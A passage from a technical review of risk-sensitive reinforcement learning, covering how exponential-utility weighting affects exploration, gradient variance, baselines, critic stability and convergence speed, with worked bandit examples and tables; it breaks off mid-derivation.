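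Jiang and colleagues prove three lemmas about a single expected update of a *softmax* policy, which gives each arm a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The first lemma concerns the ordinary gradient. If some arm is neither best nor worst, there are policies from which the ordinary update makes the best arm less likely. According to the second, for any policy and any rewards there is a level of β above which the update always makes the best arm more likely. The proof gives a sufficient level,

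β ≥ (1/Δ) · log(1/π*)

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and π* is the current probability of the best arm. The third lemma is a warning against excess. Beyond some level, raising β further makes the improvement smaller, though it remains positive.

A three-armed bandit can illustrate all three. The arms pay 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. The last column gives the relative change in the best arm's probability per unit of step size, for a small step.

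| β | Weight of the best arm | Weight of the 0.6 arm | Change in the best arm's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.21 | 0.071 | −5.9% |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.020 | −1.3% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.008 | −0.04% |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.001 | +1.1% |
| 16 | 5.34 | −0.054 | +10.1% |
| 50 | 1.98 | −0.020 | +3.8% |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.010 | +1.9% |

At β = 0, the best arm has by far the largest weight, but its probability still falls. The expected change in an arm's score is its weight times its probability, and the middle arm is 95 times as likely to be chosen as the best arm. The middle arm's reward of 0.6 is only 0.02 above the average of 0.58, but 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 is larger than the best arm's 0.42 × 0.01 = 0.0042. Raising β in effect raises the average to which the middle arm's reward is compared. When β is high enough, the middle arm's weight becomes negative and probability shifts from it to the best arm.

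Risk aversion makes exploration worse. At β = −4, the worst arm has a weight of −1.73, so the update quickly lowers its probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the arm the agent already chooses often. As the agent learns to avoid the arm with reward 0, it also moves further from choosing the arm with reward 1.

The third lemma follows from the two factors in the weight, 1/β and the ratio exp(βr(a)) / E[exp(βr)]. The ratio cannot exceed 1/π*, which is 100 here, and it has almost reached that limit for the best arm at β = 50. Beyond that point only 1/β changes, so doubling β halves the whole update. A larger step size would offset this slowdown in an exact calculation, but an agent that estimates its updates from samples is less able to increase its step size.

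In the experiment, β = 4 was enough for improvement, although the second lemma would usually need a higher β to guarantee it. With a reward gap of at most 0.4, the lemma guarantees improvement at β = 4 only if the policy already picks the best arm at least 20% of the time. In the three-arm example, the lemma guarantees improvement only once β reaches 11.5, but the probability of picking the best arm starts to increase once β exceeds about 2.1.

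This result needs two qualifications. First, the "trapped" agents may have been stuck only for the length of the experiment. *Small steps no more* proves that the plain gradient method eventually finds the best arm in problems of this kind, so the agents at 0.6 were probably on a long plateau. Second, the lemmas describe the average update. If an agent picks the best arm with probability 0.01 and draws 16 samples, it misses that arm in 85% of batches, and no value of β can reward an arm the agent didn't try. Risk-seeking weights keep common, mediocre results from outweighing a rare success, but only once the agent has sampled that success.

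For that reason, the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions, is an imperfect indicator of this kind of exploration. When Jiang and colleagues applied the same weights to language models, entropy was lowest at β = 0 but didn't rise steadily with β.

### Optimism about what the agent does not know

An agent can also explore without adding noise to its actions. The usual principle is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, in which the agent adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions and then takes the action with the highest total. If the action turns out badly, its estimate falls and the agent tries another.

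A cautious agent can also use a bonus to encourage exploration, but the bonus must raise the action's estimated value. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) estimate w, the average of exp(β(r + V(s′))) over past visits, and calculate the value of an action as (1/β) log w. They add a bonus to w when β is positive and subtract it when β is negative, because a negative β means that a smaller w gives a higher value. With β = −1 and w = 0.2, for example, the value is 1.61. Subtracting a bonus of 0.05 from w raises the value to 1.90, while adding 0.05 would lower it to 1.39 and discourage the agent from trying the action again.

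The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and its size also depends on β and the length of the episode. Fei and colleagues use it to bound regret (the value lost while learning), which grows exponentially with |β|. Their agent always takes the action with the highest optimistic value and adds no random actions, so exploration itself is not a source of risk within an episode. An agent can therefore be averse to randomness in its environment and still be optimistic about what it has not yet learned.

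In *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, O'Donoghue (2018) derives optimism from exponential utility. He distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness of the process. After many tosses of a bent coin, one knows its chance of heads almost exactly, but the next toss is still random. His method, K-learning, is risk-seeking only towards epistemic uncertainty.

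The agent keeps a probability distribution over what each action's average reward might be, and applies the entropic certainty equivalent to that distribution. In a bandit where this distribution is normal, with mean m and variance σ²/(n + 1) after n tries, the result is

K = m + βσ²/(2(n + 1))

The agent then picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βK), so β alone sets both the size of the bonus and the randomness of the choice. Suppose β = 5 and σ = 1. An action with an estimated average of 0.5 after 99 tries has K = 0.525. A second action, with an estimate of 0.4 after 3 tries, has K = 1.025, and the agent picks it 92% of the time. If the second action's estimate is still 0.4 after 24 tries, its K has fallen to 0.5 and the agent picks it 47% of the time.

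In problems with many steps, the agent adds a similar bonus for its uncertainty about where actions lead, and works backwards through the episode. β rises roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The agent therefore becomes more risk-seeking as it learns, but its uncertainty about frequently tried actions shrinks faster, so the bonus for those actions fades. *Regret* is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. O'Donoghue proves that the average regret of K-learning grows only with the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the agent can maintain these probability distributions and replan before each episode. The paper leaves open the problem of bounding regret for a version that learns directly from experience.

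A later paper, *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020), describes K-learning as an approximation to Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent picks each action with the probability that it is the best.

A badly chosen β can hurt learning even when the risk preference applies to the right kind of uncertainty. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested fixed values of β, applied to uncertainty about the environment, in a small grid world. Over about 100 runs, regret increased as the agents became more risk-seeking, and the researchers describe the most risk-seeking agents as over-exploring. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an easy environment, then, extra exploration can increase regret without any benefit. The experiment did not use the schedule for β that K-learning's bound relies on.

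### Adding a constant to every reward

Some effects on exploration have nothing to do with risk. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding a constant b to each reward changes exploration in a value learner, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged when all episodes have the same length or never end.

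Adding a constant b to every reward changes every true value by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.5 lowers all values by 50. A neural network's estimates usually start near zero, so after this shift they are far too high. As the network learns, its estimates fall for the actions the agent tries but stay high for untried actions, so the agent tries those next. A positive shift makes untried actions look worse than they are, so the agent keeps choosing actions it has already tried.

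Sun and colleagues tested reward shifts with deep Q-learning on five tasks that are hard to explore, four in grid mazes and one in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration. They also tried a popular curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. In its usual form, the bonus made deep Q-learning perform worse than it did with no bonus. The bonus starts out positive everywhere, so it acts as a positive shift. It helped once they subtracted a constant so that it never exceeded zero. When agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data and could not explore, positive shifts helped and negative ones hurt.

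Applying an exponential function to each reward also shifts the rewards up or down. For rewards between 0 and 1, exp(βr)/β runs from −1 to −0.37 at β = −1 and from 1 to 2.72 at β = 1. Initial value estimates of zero are therefore optimistic for a risk-averse agent (β < 0) and pessimistic for a risk-seeking one (β > 0), so the risk-averse agent may well explore more. Using (exp(βr) − 1)/β instead keeps a reward of 0 at 0 for both agents. An experimenter who compares exploration at different values of β without removing the shift could easily mistake its effect for an effect of risk sensitivity.

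In a policy gradient the constant acts on the baseline instead, with the consequences seen earlier in the experiment by Chung and colleagues.

### When pessimism widens exploration

In experiments by Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022, *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*), moderately pessimistic agents kept more exploration noise than neutral ones and finished with better policies, the opposite of what Nass and colleagues warned.

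One method ranks the episodes in each batch by return and multiplies each episode's contribution to the gradient by a factor that depends on its rank. The factor multiplies the *advantage* A, which measures how much better an action did than the agent expected in that state. The method's pessimistic setting counts an episode at the 16th percentile about 2.7 times as heavily as one at the 84th.

For a policy that draws each action a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a sampled action pushes σ in proportion to

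((a − μ)²/σ² − 1) · A/σ

About 68% of actions fall within one standard deviation of the mean, where the derivative of the log-probability with respect to σ is negative. Updates on these actions shrink σ when the advantage is positive and increase it when the advantage is negative. Training usually shrinks σ because actions near the mean come to be the good ones. Pessimistic factors give more weight to bad episodes, which contain more negative advantages, so they slow the decline in σ and may reverse it.

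Markowitz and colleagues trained each agent five times on each of six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push objects among obstacles whose positions change between episodes. In five of the tasks, one pessimistic setting gave a higher total reward and fewer accidents than two standard neutral methods, and a milder setting did the same in the sixth. They caution that exploration can't be the whole explanation, because another method in their comparison kept even more noise and received less reward. They suspect that constantly focusing on bad episodes also helps, by directing learning to wherever the agent is currently weakest.

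The formula above partly explains why risk aversion shrinks the noise in one study and preserves it in the other. A bad outcome enlarges σ if the action was close to the mean and shrinks it if the action was far out. The problem studied by Nass and colleagues is deterministic, and the worst outcomes come from the most extreme actions on the side away from the target, so penalising them narrows the policy. In Safety Gym the obstacles are random, and many bad episodes presumably happen while the robot is doing what it usually does. Penalising those episodes pushes it away from its usual actions.

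The same distinction applies to optimism. In the 100-armed bandit, a high reward can only come from a better arm, so it is right to reinforce it strongly. With random obstacles, the best episodes may just have had easy layouts. Markowitz and colleagues say their optimistic agents become "myopic", improving what already went well and neglecting the rest.

The two studies also use different weights, even when they emphasise bad episodes equally. Suppose returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the advantage is the return minus its average. The pessimistic setting of Markowitz and colleagues then gives each episode the same factor as exponential weighting at β = −0.5. They multiply the advantage by this factor, whereas the entropic gradient subtracts 1 from the factor and divides the result by β.

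| Method | Weight one standard deviation below average | Weight one standard deviation above average | Average over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Entropic, β = −0.5 | −0.91 | +0.93 | 0 |
| Rank factor times advantage | −1.45 | +0.54 | −0.5 |

The entropic weights average zero, while the rank-based ones are negative on average, much as if the agent used too high a baseline. Markowitz and colleagues argue that a baseline leaves their average update unchanged, but their proof treats an episode's factor as fixed, when it depends on the episode's rank and therefore on the actions taken. In the three-action experiment of Chung and colleagues, a high baseline kept agents from committing too early. Some of the extra exploration in Safety Gym may therefore come from how the method applies caution to the gradient, and an agent trained on the entropic objective at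 the same strength may not explore as much.

Neither study shows what happens in other settings. Markowitz and colleagues tested only continuous actions and list discrete ones for future experiments. It seems reasonable to expect mild pessimism to preserve exploration when bad outcomes mostly come from chance or from the agent's usual behaviour, and to suppress exploration when they mostly come from trying something unusual.

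### Caution that comes from sampling alone

An agent can appear risk-averse even without a reward transformation. Suppose it can take a known reward of 0.8 or toss a fair coin that pays 0 or 2. The coin pays 1 on average, so a risk-neutral agent should prefer it. But if the agent tosses the coin once and then always takes the action with the higher average reward so far, a first toss that pays 0 will make it choose the 0.8 from then on.

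In half of all runs, the first toss pays 0, so the coin's average is 0 and the agent never tosses it again. If the first toss pays 2, the agent continues, but it stops for good if the average ever drops below 0.8. In total, it abandons the coin in about 75% of runs. An observer who saw only the final choices would mistake most of these agents for risk-averse ones with β below −0.41, the threshold below which the sure payment is the better choice.

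Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the *hot stove effect*, in which learners repeat what has worked, stop sampling an option that looks bad, and so never find out that it was better than it looked. If an option looks better than it is, the learner keeps choosing it and corrects the estimate. This biases learners against risky options, whose early results are the most likely to mislead, and against new ones, which they may need practice to use well. Denrell and March offer this as an alternative explanation for caution in people and organisations that others attribute to character or culture.

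Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who sample an option less often, without avoiding it entirely, when they believe it is inferior. These learners still correct overestimates more thoroughly than underestimates.

One remedy is to learn more slowly. If the agent starts with the correct estimate of 1 and moves it halfway towards each result, a single reward of 0 lowers the estimate to 0.5, and the agent stops trying the option. If it moves the estimate only a tenth of the way, it takes three zeros in a row at the start to make it stop. With a constant step size, the agent still stops eventually, because a long enough run of zeros will come. Denrell and March find that imprecise choices and unreliable memory also reduce the bias, but they make the agent stick longer with options that really are poor.

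In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel and colleagues found the same kind of caution in simulated bumblebees. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find good learning rules for a small neural network that controlled a bee foraging for nectar. Bees with the evolved rules responded quickly when rewards changed and avoided flowers with variable nectar. They avoided these flowers even when their rules had evolved in a world without risk, so the preference can't have been an adaptation to risk. Niv and colleagues support the explanation with a mathematical analysis and experiments on a mobile robot. A study of house sparrows, *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, likewise treats avoiding unsuccessful options as one way animals may learn to be risk-averse.

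A utility function that is too weak to change the best action can still make an agent abandon that action more often after bad luck. For example, an agent might choose between a sure 0.8 and a fair coin toss that pays 2 or 0. At β = −0.3 the toss has a certainty equivalent of 0.852, so a mildly cautious agent should prefer it, as a risk-neutral agent does. But if the cautious agent judges the coin by the certainty equivalent of its own past tosses, it gives up when fewer than about 47% of them have paid 2, whereas the neutral agent gives up only below 40%.

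## Effects on the variance of the gradient

A policy gradient agent estimates its gradient from a batch of episodes, so the estimate varies between batches. Weighting episodes exponentially by return usually increases this variance, because a few episodes with extreme returns can outweigh all the others. The weights also change the average size of the updates and act like a shifted baseline, and experiments often don't separate these effects from the change in variance.

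### From the objective to the update

Let p(τ) be the probability of an episode τ under the current policy. The average of exp(βR) is the sum of p(τ) · exp(βR(τ)) over all episodes. To differentiate it, use the identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p. The policy's parameters affect log p(τ) only through the probabilities of the chosen actions, so the gradient of exponential utility is

(1/β) · E[exp(βR) · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)]

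where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. As noted earlier, the logarithm in the entropic objective J divides this gradient by E[exp(βR)]. Since E[exp(βR)] equals exp(βJ), the entropic gradient is

(1/β) · E[exp(β(R − J)) · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)]

The gradients of exponential utility and the entropic objective always point in the same direction, but the ratio of their lengths changes during training in proportion to E[exp(βR)]. Suppose β = −0.1 and the agent's return improves from about 20 to about 100, with little variation between episodes. E[exp(βR)] falls from 0.135 to 0.000045, so the gradient of exponential utility shrinks about 3,000-fold relative to the entropic one. At β = 0.1 it grows by the same factor. With a fixed step size, a cautious agent (β < 0) trained on exponential utility therefore takes smaller steps as it improves, while a bold one (β > 0) takes larger steps.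 Optimisers such as Adam, which Noorani and colleagues used, divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels much of this difference.

### How uneven weights add noise

If returns are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(βR) is exp(βm + β²σ²/2) and the average of its square is exp(2βm + 2β²σ²). The variance of the weight, divided by the square of its average, is therefore

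exp(β²σ²) − 1

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted episodes that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. For N episodes with weights w, it is (Σw)²/Σw², which for large N is about N · exp(−β²σ²).

| Size of βσ | Relative variance of the weight | Effective fraction of episodes | Variance of the gradient estimate (neutral = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 78% | 1.1 |
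| 1 | 1.7 | 37% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 54 | 1.8% | 13 |
| 3 | 8,102 | 0.012% | 900 |

With |β|σ = 3, a batch of 10,000 episodes is worth about one.

The last column applies when both agents subtract their average weight, a single action explains little of the variation in return, and changing the policy shifts the average return without changing its spread. Under these assumptions, the average entropic gradient is the same for every β, and the variance of its estimate is (exp(β²σ²) − 1)/(β²σ²) times that of a neutral agent. A cautious agent with |β|σ = 2 would need about 13 times as many episodes as a neutral agent to estimate the gradient equally precisely. The effective sample size implies a factor of 55, which overstates the loss of precision in this case.

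Noise also increases with episode length. If each step's reward has a standard deviation of 1 and steps are independent, σ is the square root of the number of steps. At β = −0.1, the effective fraction is 37% for episodes of 100 steps, 1.8% for 400 steps and 0.012% for 900 steps.

The sign of β drops out of these formulas because the normal distribution is symmetric, but it matters when returns are skewed. Suppose an agent earns 10 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The standard deviation is about 1, so the normal formula gives an effective fraction of 37% at β = −1 and at β = 1. The true figures are 1% and 99%. The cautious agent's estimate depends almost entirely on the rare failures, while the bold agent weights nearly all episodes equally. If the agent instead earns 0 in 99% of episodes and 10 in the rest, the figures swap. Caution is therefore especially noisy for an agent that usually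 succeeds and occasionally fails badly. (CVaR methods go further and discard every episode outside the worst fraction α.)

This noise may not be visible in a single batch. With a 1% failure rate, about 60% of batches of 50 episodes contain no failure, so all their weights are equal and the effective sample size appears to be the full 50. Estimating the entropic gradient from such a batch also introduces a bias. At β = −1, failures should carry 99.6% of the total weight. If the agent divides each weight by the batch average, failures carry almost all the weight in batches that contain one and none in the others, which averages to about 39%. With small batches, the agent is therefore less cautious than its β implies. Estimating the gradient of exponential utility requires no such division, so the estimate is unbiased at any batch size, but the updates are very uneven.

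### What the baseline does

*Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* shows that the entropic gradient tends to the ordinary gradient with a mean baseline as β goes to zero. In that limit, the average update is

E[∇ log π · (R − E[R])]

Nass and colleagues conclude that the risk-sensitive gradient "automatically" has lower variance than the plain one. If it does, the reduction comes from the baseline, which a risk-neutral agent can also use.

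The conclusion also needs a correction, because the limit describes the average update and not the individual samples. For small β, a sampled weight is

(1/β) · exp(β(R − J)) ≈ 1/β + (R − J)

The term 1/β averages out over many samples, but at β = 0.01 it adds 100 to every weight. Under the table's assumptions, subtracting 1/β reduces the variance of the estimate about 100-fold at |β|σ = 0.1 and hardly at all at |β|σ = 3. The policy gradient of Jiang and colleagues includes this subtraction, and Nass and colleagues mention an additive baseline as an option.

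Noorani and colleagues similarly say that exponential utility provides a "natural baseline". They expand exp(βR)/β as 1/β + R + βR²/2 + … and treat everything except R as the baseline. Only the constant term is a valid baseline, because the later terms depend on the return and therefore on the action. The constant is equivalent to a baseline of 10 for the cautious agent (β = −0.1) and −10 for the bold agent (β = 0.1).

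Without a further baseline, the weights are all negative for a risk-averse agent, as in the earlier three-action example, and all positive for a risk-seeking agent. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues used natural policy gradient on two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, which makes both weights positive. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs ended on the worse action.

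A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, where the agent had to pass goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. This experiment also compared pairs of baselines that gave equally noisy gradients. Agents with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. With the baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, agents settled on a policy that reached no goal in time. Higher baselines tended to give higher returns, although those agents didn't fully converge to the best policy.

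Lower variance can harm learning. Chung and colleagues prove that in a problem with three actions, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline can converge to a suboptimal action. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards gives higher variance, but leads to the best action with probability one. With that baseline, every update makes the best action more likely, whichever action the agent samples. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* similarly finds that a value function baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, while the variance of natural policy gradient is unbounded with or without it.

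Subtracting the average weight as a baseline reverses the effect of β on exploration. The weight becomes (exp(β(R − J)) − 1)/β, which is positive exactly when the return R exceeds the certainty equivalent J. A cautious agent (β < 0) has a lower J than a neutral one, so it reinforces more of the actions it tries. Suppose three actions have fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy picks them equally often. Then J is 0.26 at β = −4, 0.57 at β = 0 and 0.79 at β = 4. Only the bold agent (β = 4) has a J between the best and second-best rewards, so only its updates make the middle action less likely. Whether the cautious or the bold agent commits early to one action can therefore depend on whether the programmer subtracted a baseline.

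An experiment by Noorani and colleagues on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing up, also suggests that risk preference is not the main cause of faster learning. A risk-neutral policy gradient failed to solve the task without a baseline but succeeded with one. Agents with β = −0.1 and β = 0.1 also succeeded, and the average scores of the successful agents did not differ significantly. In the standard version of the task, every step gives a reward of −1, so the plain returns are all negative. The weights at β = −0.1 are also negative, yet that agent learned, so the sign of the weights can't be the whole explanation. The contrast between good and bad episodes may matter more. Returns of −50 and −99 differ by a factor of 2, but their exponential weights at β = ±0.1 differ by a factor of 134. A baseline also increases this contrast.

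The baseline explanation is weaker for Cart-Pole, where adding a baseline to the neutral agent made no significant difference. The exponential may have helped by changing which steps received the largest updates. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and each action's weight depends on the discounted reward still to come. At β = −0.1, an action one step before the fall has a weight of −9.0 and an action 100 steps before it has a weight of −0.02, so the cautious agent learns mostly from the actions just before a fall. At β = 0.1, the same two actions have weights of 11 and about 5,700, so the bold agent learns mostly from actions followed by a long period of balance. Either emphasis could plausibly speed up learning.

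### Rewards earned before the action

Ordinary policy gradient methods reduce variance by ignoring rewards that came before an action, since the action can't have influenced them. This doesn't change the average update when each action's gradient is weighted by a sum of rewards. With exponential utility, past rewards multiply that weight instead of adding to it, so dropping them can change the objective.

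Noorani and colleagues drop past rewards on the grounds that they are independent of later actions. That isn't true in general, because past rewards can be related to the state in which the agent now acts. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of −2 or 0, with equal probability, and then chooses between options A and B without knowing which it received. Option A gives a reward of 1 after a loss and 0 otherwise. Option B gives 0 after a loss and 1.5 otherwise. At β = −1, A has a certainty equivalent of −0.62 and B has −1.34, so the agent should choose A, whose reward offsets part of the loss. If the calculation ignores the initial loss, the certainty equivalents are 0.38 for A and 0.49 for B, and the update favours B.

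*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) derives a correct gradient that doesn't require weighting whole episodes. It replaces the return with the value of each action and weights each state by how often it would occur if episodes had probabilities proportional to p(τ) · exp(βR(τ)). For a cautious agent, this puts more weight on states that tend to come with bad outcomes. If the policy has separate parameters for every state, the weighting changes only the relative step sizes. In a neural network, states share parameters, so the weighting can change which policy the agent learns.

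### Learning exponential values

An *actor-critic* method reduces noise by training a second model, the critic, to estimate values, so that the policy (the actor) can be updated without complete returns. The target for an entropic critic is r + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]. Estimating this target from a single sampled next state, the obvious approach, fails because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. This leaves r + V(s′), so the critic learns risk-neutral values whatever β is.

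*Exponential temporal-difference learning* avoids this, as one of the algorithms of Thoppe and colleagues does, by learning Z = exp(βV) instead of V. Without discounting, Z satisfies

Z(s) = E[exp(βr) · Z(s′)]

so one transition gives an unbiased target. Noorani and colleagues built an actor-critic algorithm called R-AC on this idea, with an approximation for discounted rewards. (Their printed actor update divides by |β|. For negative β it has to divide by β, or the agent would learn to seek low returns.)

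On Cart-Pole, R-AC agents with β = −0.001 and β = 0.005 trained for 2,000 episodes, while the neutral actor-critic needed 5,000 for similar performance. The risk-sensitive agents also varied less between runs. Such small values of β barely change the risk preference, but they change the critic's targets. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary values can reach 100, while exp(βV) at β = −0.001 stays between 0.90 and 1. Neural networks often learn more easily when their targets span a narrow range, so rescaling might explain part of the gain. A neutral agent with rewards divided by 1,000 would have been a useful control.

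Larger values of β cause numerical problems. Pereira Neto (2023), in *Risk Sensitivity with Exponential Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends that networks learn the certainty equivalent and convert to exponentials only within the update. For a step size α, the update is

V ← (1/β) log[(1 − α) · exp(βV) + α · exp(β · target)]

To prevent overflow, the program takes the larger exponential out of the sum before computing the logarithm.

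Pereira Neto proves that this rule and the rule that applies an exponential to the prediction error have the same limit, and finds in experiments that averaging exponentials is more stable. This is probably because transforming the prediction error can cause the overshooting described earlier. With β = −1, α = 0.1 and an estimate 5 above its target, transforming the prediction error lowers the estimate by 14.7. Averaging exponentials lowers it by 2.8 and can never overshoot, because the new estimate always lies between the old one and the target.

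The statistical noise remains even when overflow is prevented. With the same β and α, a single outcome of −100 moves an estimate of 0 to about −98. Each later outcome of 0 raises the estimate by only 0.105, so it takes more than 900 of them to recover fully.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues instead train a model to predict the next state and use it to replace the logarithm of an average with a simpler lower bound. This makes the critic more stable but biased. Once the model matches the environment, the critic learns the ordinary average of the next state's value, plus a term for how unpredictable that state is. The bias disappears when transitions are deterministic, but then there is no environmental risk to measure.

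### A test on Cart-Pole

Granados and Pacheco tested critics on Cart-Pole, where always balancing the pole until the time limit is best for every β, so a cautious agent that performs badly there has failed to learn.

One experiment compared DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, with critics that represented Z directly, using β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. Training lasted 200,000 steps. The estimates and gradients were almost zero for both negative values of β and orders of magnitude larger than DQN's for both positive values, where the gradients exploded. The agent learned the task with only one of the four values.

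The size of the exponentials accounts for much of this. If a well-balanced pole has a value of 100, then Z is about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 1, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format to hold. At β = −1 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for the format to store accurately. At β = ±0.1 the values fit, but they still range over a factor of about 22,000.

Granados and Pacheco's solution is an algorithm called rsEAC. Its network outputs a number x that represents log Z, and training reduces the squared difference between exp(x) and exp(y), where y is the logarithm of the target. The gradient with respect to x is proportional to

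exp(x) · (exp(x) − exp(y))

This gradient still depends heavily on the value of the state, so working with logarithms isn't enough by itself. At β = −0.1, an error of a given size produces a gradient about 66 million times larger in a state with value 10 than in one with value 100, so a risk-averse critic would learn almost nothing about high-value states.

The algorithm therefore splits the gradient into exp(x + max(x, y)) and a remainder between −1 and 1. It shifts the exponent of the first factor by its largest value in the batch when β is positive, or its smallest when β is negative, and then clips the result. In the simulated robot tasks described below, the clip was 5, so the largest of these factors was at most 148 times the smallest. With all these changes, the agents learned optimal policies on Cart-Pole at all four values of β. The earlier failures therefore came from the training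 method rather than the agents' attitudes to risk.

The formula suggests that clipping can weaken the risk preference, because all of the risk sensitivity comes from the factor that the algorithm clips. The rest of the formula treats overestimates and underestimates symmetrically. If clipping gives both outcomes of the fair coin paying 0 or 2 the same factor, the estimate at β = −1 settles at 1, the risk-neutral value, instead of 0.566. For negative β and a clip of 5, clipping affects states whose value is more than roughly 2.5/|β| below the best in the batch, which is 50 units of reward at β = −0.05. Cart-Pole can't show whether clipping weakens the risk preference, because its transitions are deterministic and the critic's target therefore doesn't depend on how it weights different outcomes.

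### Tests with real risk

Granados and Pacheco also tested tasks where caution should change behaviour. In a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, agents that stored a separate exponential value for each state and action took a longer, safer path at β = −1 and walked beside the cliff at β = 1. At β = −10 the values exploded and the agent could not reach its goal, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks. This failure is harder to interpret than those on Cart-Pole, since extreme caution alone could keep an agent from the goal. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and the discount factor was 0.85, so the total discounted penalty for wandering forever was at most 6.7, less than the penalty of 10 for falling off the cliff.

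One experiment used a version of the pole-balancing task with continuous actions and added random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on one side of the track. Over five runs, rsEAC avoided that side at β = −1 and preferred it at β = 1, with high returns in both cases. R-AC learned poor policies at both settings.

The largest tests used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot could earn reward by moving in either direction, but one direction led to a region with random extra rewards, which had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. Each algorithm had ten runs of a million steps on each robot. The rsEAC agents spent little time in the noisy regions and outperformed R-AC on every robot. Their final performance was comparable to that of mean-variance policy iteration on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and better on Ant.

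The comparison with R-AC may exaggerate the benefit of the stabilising changes, because Granados and Pacheco selected β from different ranges for the two algorithms. They chose from −1, −0.1, −0.05 and −0.01 for R-AC, and from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025 for rsEAC. This difference could matter a lot under the formula for normal returns, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays in a region where the noise has a standard deviation of 10 has a return with a standard deviation of about 71.

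| β | Size of βσ | Effective fraction of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0025 | 0.18 | 97% |
| −0.01 | 0.71 | 60% |
| −0.05 | 3.5 | 0.0004% |

These fractions apply to weights on whole returns, and a critic can reduce the noise by averaging over many transitions. Even so, none of the R-AC settings was as mild as β = −0.0025, although Noorani and colleagues had used −0.001 in their Cart-Pole experiments. Testing both algorithms at the same values of β would show how much of the difference comes from the stabilising changes.

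## Effects on the speed of convergence

The speed of convergence would depend on β even if every gradient were exact, although gradient noise also slows some agents more than others. β determines for which policies the entropic objective is steep and for which it is nearly flat. A cautious agent can therefore appear to learn nothing for most of its training and then improve quickly. Whether it counts as a slow learner depends on when the experimenter measures its performance and how they define speed.

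### What counts as faster

Researchers who report faster learning usually count the updates or episodes until the average return reaches a set level, the gradient becomes small, or the learning curve stops fluctuating.

If the agents have the same best policy, the fairest way to compare their speed is to count the updates each needs to reach a given average return. The return should be measured in untransformed reward, because the same progress on the agents' own objectives can correspond to different performance at different β. Suppose an episode returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with β = 4 reaches half of the highest possible entropic value when it succeeds in 12% of episodes, while an agent with β = −4 must succeed in 88%.

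Theorists often count the updates needed to reach an approximate *first-order stationary point*, a policy at which the length of the objective's gradient is below some threshold ε. This is a modest goal, but general results about gradient methods guarantee little more for problems with plateaus and local peaks. However, it is an unfair way to compare two objectives, because halving an objective halves its gradient, so the agent gets below the threshold sooner without having learned any more.

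A steady learning curve is also ambiguous, because a curve is steady both when the agent is stuck and when it succeeds almost every time. The success rate in a batch of ten episodes has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points when the agent succeeds half the time, but only 3 points when it succeeds 99% of the time.

Worst-case bounds such as those of Fei and colleagues apply to the hardest problems in a class, so they are of little use for predicting how fast a typical run converges.

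### One success probability

The effect of β on speed is easiest to see in a problem with one parameter. An agent succeeds with probability p, for a return of 1, and otherwise gets 0. The parameter θ sets p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Since returns take only two values, all agents rank all policies by p, so any difference between them is a difference in learning. The entropic objective is

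J = (1/β) log(1 + p(exp(β) − 1))

and its slope with respect to p is (exp(β) − 1)/(β(1 + p(exp(β) − 1))). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor enters the calculation twice, once in converting the slope into a gradient for θ and once in converting the movement of θ back into a change in p. If the agent follows the exact gradient in small steps, then

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² · (exp(β) − 1) / (β(1 + p(exp(β) − 1)))

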